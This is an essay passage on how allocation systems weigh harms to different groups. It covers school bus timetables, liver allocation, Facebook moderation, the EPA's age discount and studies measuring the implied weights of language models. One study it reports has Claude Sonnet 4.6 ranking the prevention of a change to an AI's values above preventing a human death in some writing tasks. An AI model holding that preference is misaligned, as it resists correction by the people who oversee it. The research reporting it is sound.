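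District officials decided how much each penalty should count. After a consultation that began in 2016, they wanted to start high schools later, send fewer young children home after 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, spend less on buses and more on classrooms, and treat different groups of pupils fairly. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved a policy with these aims, and the district published a timetable.

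The new timetable would have cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But many young children would have had to start as early as 7:15. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), start times would have changed at 84% of schools, and by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools.

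Superintendent Tommy Chang defended the plan as fairer to Black and Latino pupils. WGBH (2017) reported the district's figures for elementary schools:

| Elementary pupils | Started before 8:00 in 2017 | Would start before 8:00 under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino | 27% | Just under half |
| Black | 31% | Just under half |

The plan closed the racial gap among young children by giving all of them more early starts. The gains went mostly to teenagers. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* reports that about 54% of pupils in every major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white pupils before. This figure is more favourable, but it covers pupils of all ages, including teenagers.

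The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed the plan along with two other groups. Their *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, from Lawyers for Civil Rights, argues that parents of colour are more likely to have low-paid jobs with little flexibility. A school day that ends at 1:15 would therefore harm their families more than white families with the same hours, even though the district had equalised start times between racial groups. After-school care for two children at one Boston YMCA cost over $700 a month.

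### Who protested in Boston

More than 80 people signed up to speak at a School Committee meeting a week after the vote, and WGBH described Chang's audience there as mostly white. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls the MIT team showing him a photograph of protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up about 15% of the school population. The team also noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city.

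Opposition to the plan extended beyond rich white parents. The most visible protesters were mostly white, but Black and Latino families and the organisations that spoke for them also opposed it. One speaker at the same meeting was a single mother of five who already couldn't afford after-school care. About 100 people came to a later meeting in Mattapan, a mostly Black neighbourhood. The Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan* describes a father there whose three children would have had three different start times. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, but the signatures don't show the signers' race or income.

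Some of these people had information that the district had missed or misunderstood. The Henderson Inclusion School, where about 42% of the 852 pupils had special needs, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* recounts that officials told parents they had thought earlier times would suit these pupils because the earlier buses were more reliable. Parents said the change would seriously harm their children. The district had surveyed families beforehand, but schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates. Chang admitted the outreach "was not deep enough".

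The district's main aims concerned each school's start time, not how much it would change. A family that had arranged its work and childcare around a 9:30 start could therefore suffer a large harm that the formula barely counted. Michelle Wu, the City Council's president, proposed limiting changes in each school's start time to an hour a year, and threatened to vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead.

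The city could have added a penalty for large changes and run the software again, since Bertsimas and colleagues say their method can include such concerns. Instead, the district shelved the plan on December 22. Chang wrote that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", WGBH reported. Schools kept all their old times, including the early high school starts that few people had defended. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, two of the civil rights groups welcomed the delay for elementary schools but still supported a later start for high schools. The district also gave up savings of about $12 million a year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

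In the city's defence, families had only nine months to prepare, and officials had just discovered that they understood the effects less well than they thought. QUEST, a parents' group, reasonably asked whether a plan that shares hardship equally is a good plan. These were reasons to delay and correct the timetable, but not to keep a pattern that favoured richer neighbourhoods. The protesters had real evidence of harm, but the city conceded more than that evidence supported. Ito suspects that families who liked the new times paid less attention, which would fit Olson's account of why people with a modest stake rarely organise.

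Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on the same problem in San Francisco. Their spreadsheet let officials tick the conditions they cared about and see the resulting timetables within seconds. UVA Darden reports that the district chose new times in April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, and that a survey a year later suggested most elementary school parents and staff approved. The tool may have helped, but San Francisco also had an easier task because a state law required later starts and pupils were learning from home when the district made the change.

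### Livers and distance circles

The second dispute was about who should get a donated liver. American doctors use blood tests to give most patients a MELD score from 6 to 40, which predicts how likely they are to die within three months without a transplant. Until February 2020, the allocation system generally offered a liver to the sickest suitable patient in the donor's local area, then to patients in the surrounding region, and finally to the rest of the country. There were dozens of local areas and 11 regions.

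The new policy, known as acuity circles, replaced those boundaries with distances from the donor's hospital. The most urgent patients within 500 nautical miles (about 575 miles) come first. Patients with a MELD score of at least 37 come next, starting with those within 150 nautical miles, then 250, then 500. The system then uses the same three distances for each lower band of scores.

Suppose a liver donor dies in Alabama, where one patient has a score of 28, and a patient 500 miles away in another region has a score of 34. The old system would generally have offered the liver to the Alabama patient first, while the new one offers it to the sicker patient. The old boundaries in effect gave more weight to patients on the donor's side, and some were hard to defend. For example, a liver from Newark went to patients across New Jersey before anyone just across the river in New York City.

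In December 2017, after five years of argument, the transplant network's board had already approved a compromise that would have shared livers with the most urgent patients within 150 miles, even across the old boundaries. But some hospitals wanted broader sharing. The Markup, a news outlet that investigated the change with the *Washington Post*, traced much of the pressure to a lobbying group that New York's hospital association had founded in 2015 with the organisations that collect organs in New York City and Los Angeles.

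In July 2018, six patients from New York, Massachusetts and California sued the federal government. The hospital association helped fund the case and paid about $200,000 to the law firm. Members of the lobbying group had recruited at least four of the patients. The association also gave $57,200 to the campaigns of six New York legislators who sponsored a bill for broader sharing. The Department of Health and Human Services then told the network that it had failed to justify the compromise and had to produce a new policy by December.

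The network's liver committee recommended a version with less travel, but the board chose acuity circles. More than a dozen hospitals, mostly in the South and Midwest, sued to stop the change. A judge briefly delayed the policy and then let it take effect while the case continued.

The second lawsuit made public nearly 600 pages of emails. In one of them, Alexandra Glazier, who ran an organ collection organisation in New England and had sat on the network's board, used an obscenity about people in states with low insurance coverage and poor access to healthcare. She told The Markup that she meant the surgeons there. The network's former president had dismissed objections as "whining". In 2022 federal officials called the language in the emails "inappropriate and unacceptable".

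In a defence published by her organisation, NEDS, Glazier says the hospitals sought only her emails and selected the ones that made a long public debate look like a private scheme. The board approved the policy by 30 votes to 7, with every patient representative in favour. Experts had recommended sharing organs across wider areas since 1999. Under a federal rule from 2000, allocation shouldn't depend on where a patient lives or joins a waiting list, with exceptions for reasons such as avoiding wasted organs. No court has decided whether the old boundaries violated the rule.

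Rude emails don't show that a policy is wrong, and the case for ignoring regional boundaries was strong. But that case had existed since at least 2000. The department rejected the compromise only after a well-funded group threatened to sue and then sued, which suggests that the timing depended on power.

The lawsuit and the bill also left out that New York's organ collection organisation had nearly lost its federal contract in 2018 for poor performance. An audit found that its staff had sometimes left cases where a patient appeared brain dead and the family was interested in donation. Better collection would have shortened New York's waiting list without taking livers from anywhere else. The organisation's poor performance is a good reason to fix or replace it, but a weaker reason to let patients on the list die, since they didn't choose who collects organs in their city.

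### States that lost transplants

Alabama's hospitals performed 56 fewer liver transplants in 2021 than before the change, a fall of 44%, according to The Markup. New York and California had their highest numbers in more than a decade. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the private organisation that ran the network, replied in *Policy impact* (2023) that the policy was working as intended. In the policy's first two years, transplants rose by more than 4% nationally, the sickest patients received them at a higher rate, and fewer people on the waiting list died or became too sick for a transplant.

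UNOS also objected to comparing two single years, especially as the pandemic began just after the policy did. That is fair, but when UNOS compared the two years before the change with the two years after, Alabama was still one of nine states where transplants fell by at least 10%. Transplants rose by at least 10% in eleven other states, not counting one with a very small children's programme.

UNOS's statistical argument is weaker. It reported a test that found no significant change in the number of transplants per state, and inferred that the differences had no known relationship to the policy. But the test can't rule out redistribution between states, which is what the critics alleged, because it measures only whether states' totals were generally higher or lower after the change. If one state goes from 100 transplants to 50 and another goes from 50 to 100, the test finds no difference,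 because the two lists contain the same numbers, even though 50 livers have moved.

The better reply is that, according to UNOS, removals from the waiting list for death or severe illness stayed the same or decreased in Alabama, even though transplants fell. Among the nine states with large falls in transplants, only Mississippi and Kansas had more than a 10% increase in these removals. If the aim is to prevent deaths among people on the list, these removals matter more than the number of transplants each state performs.

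However, those figures leave out people who never reach the list. Suppose two states each have 1,000 people who need a liver. One lists 500 of them and the other lists 200. If half of the listed patients in each state get a transplant, the system treats everyone on the list equally, but 25% of the people in need get a liver in the first state and only 10% in the second.

Access to the liver transplant list differs by insurance and region. McNulty (2026), in *Insurance, Region, and Ethnicity Drive Gaps in Liver Transplant Access*, reports that patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, made up 24.7% of liver listings in states that had expanded the programme and 10.6% in states that hadn't. At two large centres in Texas, the figure was 0.2%. Some of this gap is expected, because expansion gives more people Medicaid. But the Northeast also had 2.6 times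 as many listings per death from alcohol-related liver disease as the West.

Southern hospitals were therefore right that a national list can favour places where it is easier to join. But the old boundaries were a poor remedy, because they helped Alabamians who were already on the list and did nothing for a neighbour who couldn't afford to see a specialist. Helping that neighbour would require better access to insurance and doctors. The hospitals also had a financial interest, since each transplant brings in revenue. According to NEDS, their lawsuit alleged that the change would harm their finances.

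Okada (2026) makes a different argument for regional protection in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*. In Okada's mathematical model, combining regional waiting lists wastes fewer organs, because a liver that suits nobody nearby may suit someone further away. Every region could therefore gain. But a rule that treats all patients equally can take so many organs from a region with many donors that its own patients end up worse off than if it had kept a separate list. Okada proposes adjusting patients' priority so that no region loses by joining.

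Suppose two regions working alone would perform 100 and 60 transplants, and a shared list would allow 180. An equal-priority rule might split these 90 and 90. Okada's approach would guarantee the first region at least 100, leaving up to 80 for the second. This guarantee makes sense where regions are free to leave, as countries in a shared system may be. It is less convincing in the United States, where hospitals must belong to the national network for Medicare to pay for their transplants. Regions there mostly can't refuse to share, so the possibility of refusal is a weak reason to give them extra priority.

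In 2026, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, still listed acuity circles on its *Current policy & guidance* page. The planned replacement, continuous distribution, would combine medical urgency, distance and other factors into a single score, with weights based partly on surveys. In July 2025, HRSA told the network to pause work on it, and the liver committee heard that the pause was "not a cancellation" (OPTN, 2025).

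The reason for the pause was a separate problem. Organisations were offering organs out of sequence, as happens with some of the hard-to-place kidneys discussed earlier. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the pause would last until the network had corrected this. OPTN (2026) records that in March 2026 a working group was moving from assessing the problem to planning a response. So the states that lost livers in 2020 were still waiting for a new formula, and nobody had shown that it would help them.

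### Facebook's worst attacks

In Boston and in the liver dispute, people publicly pressured officials. At Facebook, executives seem to have responded partly to complaints they expected. The *Washington Post* described the Facebook episode in December 2020 and November 2021, using internal documents and interviews.

Facebook's software looked for hate speech and deleted some of it automatically. The rules were meant to be neutral, so a contemptuous remark about men or white people violated them just as one about women or Black people did. But the software was much better at finding some attacks than others, and it often missed vicious attacks on minorities. According to one internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about white people and men.

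To find out which attacks did the most harm, researchers at the company asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 posts. The users considered attacks on minorities the worst. The researchers proposed concentrating automatic removal on what they called "the worst of the worst", especially attacks against Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. The system would score each type of attack by how harmful people thought it was.

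As with the school's threshold for copied essays, the software should act at a lower probability when a missed case would do more harm. If wrongly deleting a harmless post does 1 unit of harm, the software should delete a suspected insult that would do 1 unit once the probability that it is an insult reaches 50%, and a suspected slur that would do 9 units once the probability that it is a slur reaches 10%. This is consistent with equal consideration because only the difference in harm changes the threshold.

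However, the *Post* reported that some executives, including the head of global policy, Joel Kaplan, worried that the new system would protect some groups more than others. Their objection was reasonable, because a score attached to a group's name is only a proxy for the harm a post does. A white teenager whose classmates bombard him with racial abuse may suffer more than a famous Black politician who never sees the insult aimed at her. Survey ratings also measure what people think would hurt, and most raters don't belong to the groups in question.

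These are reasons to improve the scores, for example by accounting for threats, repetition and who the target is. They don't show that treating every insult as equally harmful is more neutral. That approach also sets weights, and because the software detected insults unevenly, it protected white people and men better than the groups users thought suffered the worst attacks.

The other objection came in a document that a policy executive prepared for Kaplan, which warned of a possible backlash from "conservative partners". It had nothing to do with harm. If those partners had shown that the ratings were wrong, the company would have had a reason to change them, but a prediction that the partners would be angry is about their power. Such a prediction can influence a decision even if the partners never hear about the proposal, so there may be no letter or lawsuit to find later.

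Facebook also faced pressure from the other side. Civil rights groups had criticised its moderation for years, and in July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined an advertising boycott over hate speech. The complaints drew attention to a real failure in the software, but the boycott also threatened Facebook's revenue.

Facebook adopted part of the plan. It stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, which reduced deletions by about 10,000 posts a day. Users could still report such comments. It didn't adopt the full proposal for removing the worst attacks on minorities. A spokesman said that doing so would have meant fewer automatic removals of other hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior. That may well be true, since the proposal was to concentrate on fewer kinds of post, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't have kept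 those removals and also improved its detection of the worst attacks.

### The lower value for lives over 70

The fourth case involved a formula in a cost-benefit analysis, not AI. In the early 2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the benefits of cleaner air, including the benefits of the Bush administration's Clear Skies proposal to cut pollution from power stations. Its main estimate valued every death equally. It also published an alternative estimate that valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for someone under 70 and $2.3 million for someone older.

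An older person's death therefore counted for about 62% of a younger person's. Since air pollution kills mostly older people, this could greatly reduce a rule's estimated benefit. Suppose a rule would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, 750 of them among people over 70. The benefit is $3.7 billion if every death is valued at $3.7 million, but $2.65 billion with the lower value for older people. If the rule cost $3 billion, the lower value would make it fail a cost-benefit test that it would otherwise pass.

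The lower value came from a 1980s British survey in which older people would pay less to reduce their risk of dying. Defenders of that value could also point out that a death at 80 usually takes away fewer years than a death at 40. If harm is measured in years of life lost, the smaller figure for the older person reflects a smaller harm rather than a lower harm weight. This is a serious argument, and doctors often use life-years to compare treatments.

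But the EPA's figures didn't follow it. A healthy person of 71 can expect to live almost as long as one of 69, yet the values the formula gave their deaths differed by $1.4 million. An 80-year-old and a 71-year-old got the same value, although the 80-year-old probably had far fewer years left. The British survey also measured willingness to pay, so retired people may have offered less simply because they had less money. Newer surveys in the United States and Canada found only weak evidence that people over 70 would pay less.

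Opponents called the policy the "senior death discount". Environmental groups campaigned against it, as did AARP, which represents older Americans and had about 35 million members. People also protested at EPA public meetings about ageing and the environment. In May 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that it would stop using the discount. The White House budget office told other agencies not to use it either, and Congress later barred the EPA from using its 2004 budget for estimates that valued adult deaths differently by age.

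AARP is a large group that can organise because it offers members insurance and discounts, as Olson's theory predicts. Politicians also knew that older Americans vote in large numbers. A similar protest by prisoners would probably have achieved less, so the reversal fails the test of whether an unorganised group with the same evidence would have succeeded.

It was still a better result than North's protection from the blackout. AARP's pressure removed a lower weight without giving its members a higher one, and the change also protected older people who had never joined. Powerful groups can sometimes restore equal consideration, so a group's power is a reason to check the merits of its request separately, but not a reason to reject it.

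The campaign settled which number the EPA would use, but it didn't settle whether every death should count the same regardless of age, and nobody had the same incentive to press that question. With one value per death, saving 100 people aged 85 counts as much as saving 100 people aged 25, although the younger people would gain many more years. People who think harm depends on years lost will see this as giving too little weight to the young, while people who think everyone has an equal claim to go on living will see it as correct.

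### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

Public pressure changed the EPA's formula, but governments can also put pressure on private companies. In July 2025 President Trump did so with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. They should also be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

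One of the order's examples is directly about weighing harms. In it, a model said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone (refer to them as the wrong gender) even if this were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Read literally, that answer gives one person's distress more weight than millions of deaths, which no plausible moral theory supports. Another example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people over errors like this in February 2024, well before the order.

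The government can defend the order as an ordinary condition of purchase. An agency that uses a model to summarise benefit claims or answer citizens' questions has good reason to insist that the model doesn't favour people by race or politics. The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else, and it says that agencies should take account of technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive.

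But the order names only one ideology as a danger. Two weeks before Trump signed it, the Grok model from Elon Musk's company xAI had praised Hitler in public posts. The order's examples include inaccurate pictures of Vikings but not these posts, although praise for Hitler threatens minorities at least as clearly as those pictures insult anyone. If officials check for favouritism towards minorities more carefully than for hostility to them, a company can reduce its risk by making its model give less weight to harms that minorities suffer, without any evidence that the old weight was too high.

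The financial threat makes this more likely. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing the system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem. Developers may not want to maintain a separate version for the government, so changes they make for federal buyers could also appear in the versions the public uses.

The rules that followed were milder than the order's title suggests. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and to provide a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They were to include the new terms in new contracts and, where practicable, in existing ones. If they met that deadline, the terms should be routine in federal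 contracts for language models by late 2026.

A vendor can meet most of these requirements with paperwork, so the order may have changed what companies disclose more than how their models behave. No one can tell from the contract terms alone whether a company has quietly adjusted its model to please the government. To find out, someone would have to compare how versions from before and after the order respond to the same choices between groups.

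## Measuring the weights a system applies

Comparing two versions of a model in this way requires inferring each version's weights from its choices. Economists have a method for this that doesn't require access to a system's code. They estimate how much each of the system's decisions helped or harmed each person, then solve for the weights that would make those decisions the best available ones. These are the system's implied weights for each person or group. A system can have implied weights that its developers never chose and would be embarrassed to see.

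### Two people and one carer

Suppose a council's software has one free home-care visit on Monday and two people who need it. The visit would spare Rosa 3 units of harm and Tom 5 units, and the software sends the carer to Rosa. If it was maximising a weighted sum, then

3w₍Rosa₎ ≥ 5w₍Tom₎

so Rosa's weight is at least 1.67 times Tom's. On Tuesday a visit would spare Rosa 2 units and Tom 5, and the software sends the carer to Tom. Rosa's weight is therefore at most 2.5 times his. Each decision rules out some ratios, and enough close decisions leave only a narrow range.

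If the software can divide help between Tom and Rosa, a single decision is enough to work out their relative weights. Suppose it splits ten hours of care, and each extra hour helps a person less than the one before. Hu and Chen (2019) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that at the best split, each person's weight multiplied by their gain from a little more help is the same for both. Otherwise the software could raise the weighted total by moving a few minutes from one person to the other. So if a little more care would help Tom twice as much as Rosa, Rosa must have twice his weight. Hu and Chen also prove that the decisions of any classifier trained to minimise errors are the best ones under some set of weights.

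Real decisions are rarely perfectly consistent. If a visit on Wednesday would spare either of them 4 units and the carer goes to Tom, no pair of weights fits all three days. Analysts therefore assume that each decision contains some random error and look for the weights that make the whole set of decisions most likely.

### Indigenous households in Mexico

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, applied this method to PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor Mexican households in 1997. The government ranked households by a poverty score. It also chose at random which of 506 villages would join first, so the researchers could compare villages to estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They measured consumption, children's sick days and missed school days in 6,642 households with children.

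The score gave indigenous households 47% more priority than otherwise similar households, but indigenous households also gained much more from the payments. After accounting for this, Björkegren and colleagues found that the implied weight of an indigenous household was 11.7% lower than that of a similar non-indigenous one. With equal weights, the programme would have given indigenous households even higher priority. When the government introduced a new score in 2003, their implied weight became roughly equal to everyone else's.

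By the same estimates, the programme gave poorer households more weight, with each 1% of extra income lowering a household's weight by 0.14%. This was close to what 315 Mexican residents said they wanted in a 2021 survey. Other results were too imprecise to be useful. Taken literally, the health estimate implies that the programme treated illness in children as a benefit, although its margin of error also included more sensible values.

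### When a mistake looks like a value

An implied weight can differ from 1 because a system is wrong about the effects of its decisions. Suppose the home-care software gives Rosa and Tom equal weights but predicts twice as much benefit for Rosa as she would really get. On Monday it compares 6 units with 5 and chooses Rosa. On Tuesday it compares 4 with 5 and chooses Tom. These are the same decisions as before, and an analyst who knows the true effects will again conclude that Rosa's weight is between 1.67 and 2.5 times Tom's. In general,

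implied weight = actual weight × (predicted effect ÷ true effect)

which for Rosa is 1 × 2 = 2.

Something like this probably happened in Mexico. The government designed its score before the trial showed who gained most, so officials could hardly have meant to discount those gains. The hospital software that predicted costs is another example, since nobody chose to give Black patients' illnesses less weight.

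Tom misses Monday's visit whether the software made a wrong prediction or applied a wrong weight, but the council needs to know which. It can fix a wrong prediction by collecting better data, but to fix a wrong weight it must decide whose harm matters. If the software records its predictions, an auditor can compare them with what happened.

The method can also misestimate the weights when the analyst leaves something out. If the council sends carers to Rosa partly to give her daughter a rest, and the analyst measures only Rosa's health, the daughter's benefit will look like extra weight for Rosa.

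### How much distance counted for lungs

Until 2023, the American system for allocating donated lungs sorted patients into zones by distance from the donor's hospital. The first zone extended 250 nautical miles. Within each zone, the system sorted patients by age group and blood type, and then by a score from 0 to 100 based mainly on medical urgency. An adult 249 nautical miles away with a score of 30 therefore came before an adult of the same blood type 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90.

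The rules were public, but they didn't show how much each factor counted overall. To find out, Stewart, Wood and colleagues looked for the points formula that best reproduced 6,466 rankings of patients for adult donors' lungs (*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, 2021). In that formula, each mile of distance subtracted 0.007 points from a patient's total, and each point on the medical score added 0.04. Being 143 miles closer therefore counted as much as 25 extra points on the medical score.

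Farr (2022) said in *The Continuous Distribution Model*, a talk to healthcare staff, that distance made up about 81% of the largest possible difference between two patients' total scores. James Alcorn, who worked on the analysis, said in an interview for UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that many people were "shocked" by how heavily distance counted.

The 81% is easy to misread because it depends on how far away the furthest patient is, which was 4,415 miles in these data. The same formula would have given about 48% if every patient had been within 1,000 miles of the donor, and about 32% if every patient had been within 500 miles. The exchange rate of 143 miles for 25 medical points doesn't depend on how far away the furthest patient is, so it is the better figure to quote.

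Not all of this is a harm weight, because lungs deteriorate outside the body and a patient far away may benefit less from the same organ. The formula is also only an approximation. It would rank a patient with a score of 90 at 251 miles ahead of one with a score of 50 at 200 miles, whereas the real system did the opposite. But putting a number on distance helped people see the effect of the zones. According to Farr, modelling suggested that the proposed replacement, which adds up points without zones, would reduce deaths on the lung waiting list by more than a third.

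### Exchange rates between lives

A language model has no record of past allocations for researchers to study, but they can ask it to make thousands of choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another, and required them to answer "A" or "B" to show which they would prefer. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because models often favour an option based on its position.

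They then gave every outcome a utility that would best predict the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the gap between two outcomes' averages into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model chooses each option half the time. If the gap equals the square root in the formula, the model chooses the option with the higher average 84% of the time.

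To turn utilities into exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. One Japanese life has a utility of b₍Japan₎, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The number of American lives with the same utility is

N = e^((b₍Japan₎ − b₍US₎) / a₍US₎)

If the difference between the two b's is 2.3 and the slope a is 1, the rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life. If a is 0.5, the rate is about a hundred to one. A small error in the slope can therefore produce a huge error in the rate. In a comparison of the well-being of named individuals, one rate was 6.4 × 10²¹, which is hard to take seriously.

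For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Nigerian lives had the highest value of the eleven nationalities, followed by Pakistani and Indian lives, and American lives had the lowest. If these values are harm weights, they run almost opposite to economic and political power.

The largest models made mostly consistent choices, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, though preference learning could also contribute.

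A pseudonymous writer, Arctotherium (2025), used a similar method on newer models that October. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave saving a white person from a terminal illness an eighth as much weight as saving a Black person. GPT-5 gave nonwhite groups almost equal weight, but white people only about a twentieth as much. Most models gave men less weight than women, and gave very little weight to agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave people close to equal weight across race and sex.

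One of these results suggests that the models were partly reacting to wording. In Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value of any immigration category and "illegal aliens" had the second lowest, though the two phrases describe much the same people. A real weight on harm to these people would be the same whichever phrase was used.

### Asking the question differently

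Mazeika and colleagues' question doesn't specify what happens to the people in the option that isn't chosen, so a reader could take it to mean "which piece of news is better?" rather than "whom should we save?" One critic reran the test on GPT-4o with the published code and a clearer question. In one example, option A saved 600 Christians and let 500 Muslims die, while option B saved the Muslims and let the Christians die.

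| GPT-4o's implied rate | Original question | Question that says who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Value of a Nigerian life, if a Japanese life is 1 | 1.87 | 1.21 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the difference between them disappeared. Even with the original question, the critic got 6.2 American lives rather than ten.

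Mazeika replied that the team had meant to compare whole states of the world, so questions describing different states could reasonably get different answers. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it weakens the claim that the rates measure the value of a life. News of a rescue in Nigeria may suggest different things about the world than news of a rescue in the United States. If so, the rates combine the model's weights with its assumptions about effects, as the home-care software's implied weights did. Mazeika also reported that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering.

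*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same eleven countries using two response scales. On the four-point scale, the model had to lean towards one country in each pair, and it again favoured some countries over others. The five-point scale added a "no preference" option, which the model chose for every pair.

This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o had a strong preference that would show up however it was asked. But a hospital with one free bed has to choose between patients. If a model calls two patients equal but picks the same kind of patient whenever it has to choose, the other kind never gets the bed. When two patients really are tied, a developer can easily have the system choose at random.

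Khan and colleagues also found that changing the order or format of a survey's answer options often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people.

### The same choice in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's values stay the same across different tasks. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Sometimes a model got only the question, as in earlier studies, and sometimes it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models chose among fifty outcomes, including preventing a death in different parts of the world, receiving money, saving animals and stopping an AI system from being shut down.

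The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks, where 1 means identical. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio ranged from 1.69 for a small Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89.

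These rates are ratios of two outcomes' utilities, each measured relative to "no change", so they aren't directly comparable with "ten American lives for one Japanese life". Still, the variation is large enough to matter if such numbers are used in a decision. In the power-cut example, a weight ratio of 1.2 was enough to move the blackout from one district to the other.

The rankings were least stable where the moral stakes were high, and those of human lives and animals changed more than those of world events such as nuclear war. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

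In a separate test, the models compared countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Compared with their average across settings, all five leaned more towards richer countries when they had no task and more towards poorer ones when writing a video script. Answers to a bare question are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in other settings. For one model, changing the task significantly altered the results in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%.

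A single answer is even weaker evidence. In December 2025, Grok ranked its owner, Elon Musk, above millions of other people in answer to a hypothetical question. When someone tried the question again, it gave a different answer. Two months earlier, another version of Grok had treated groups more equally than any other model in Arctotherium's tests. The episode is a good reason to test Grok properly, but it is little evidence of the weights Grok would apply in practice.

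### Scans and waiting times

People ask chatbots for medical advice, sometimes mentioning their income, far more often than they ask them to choose between nationalities in a disaster. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 1,000 emergency cases to nine models. They kept each case's medical details the same but changed the description of the patient, which produced about 1.7 million answers.

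The models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, significantly more often for patients described as having a high income. For patients on low or middle incomes, they more often suggested basic tests or none. This comparison resembles the anonymity test from moral theory, since it varied the person while keeping the illness the same.

The study doesn't quite measure how the models weigh harms, because more treatment can be worse treatment. For example, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQ patients six or seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate, and an unnecessary CT scan exposes a patient to radiation. The models may also have assumed that poorer patients couldn't afford a scan. But leaving out a medically necessary scan for that reason gives less protection to people with less money. A doctor would do better to recommend the scan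 and then discuss the cost.

Money also affects how models value people's time. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user should accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and for each one raised the offer from $1 to as much as $25 until the model switched from "no" to "yes".

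The average was $12.20 for Europe and $7.50 for Africa, but the models differed greatly. GLM-5.2 switched at an average of $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans, while Mistral Large 3 switched at $18.50 and $16.50. National income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. The question's wording also mattered. With one version, Mistral Large 3 switched at $25 for users from every country.

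A lower payment in a poorer country doesn't necessarily mean that the system gives the harm less weight. A dollar usually matters more to someone with less money, so $1.10 in one country might make up for as much inconvenience as $6.30 in another. An assistant that helps a Kenyan user bargain with a Kenyan dentist may reasonably take local prices into account.

The same numbers become harm weights when a system uses them to decide who waits. Suppose an airline's software has to delay either one European passenger or five African ones, and it minimises total compensation using GLM-5.2's averages. Delaying the five costs $5.50 in total and delaying the one costs $6.30, so the five wait. The model's estimate of each payment might be accurate, but it is unfair to treat the payments as a measure of how much each delay matters.

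### Models that hand out work

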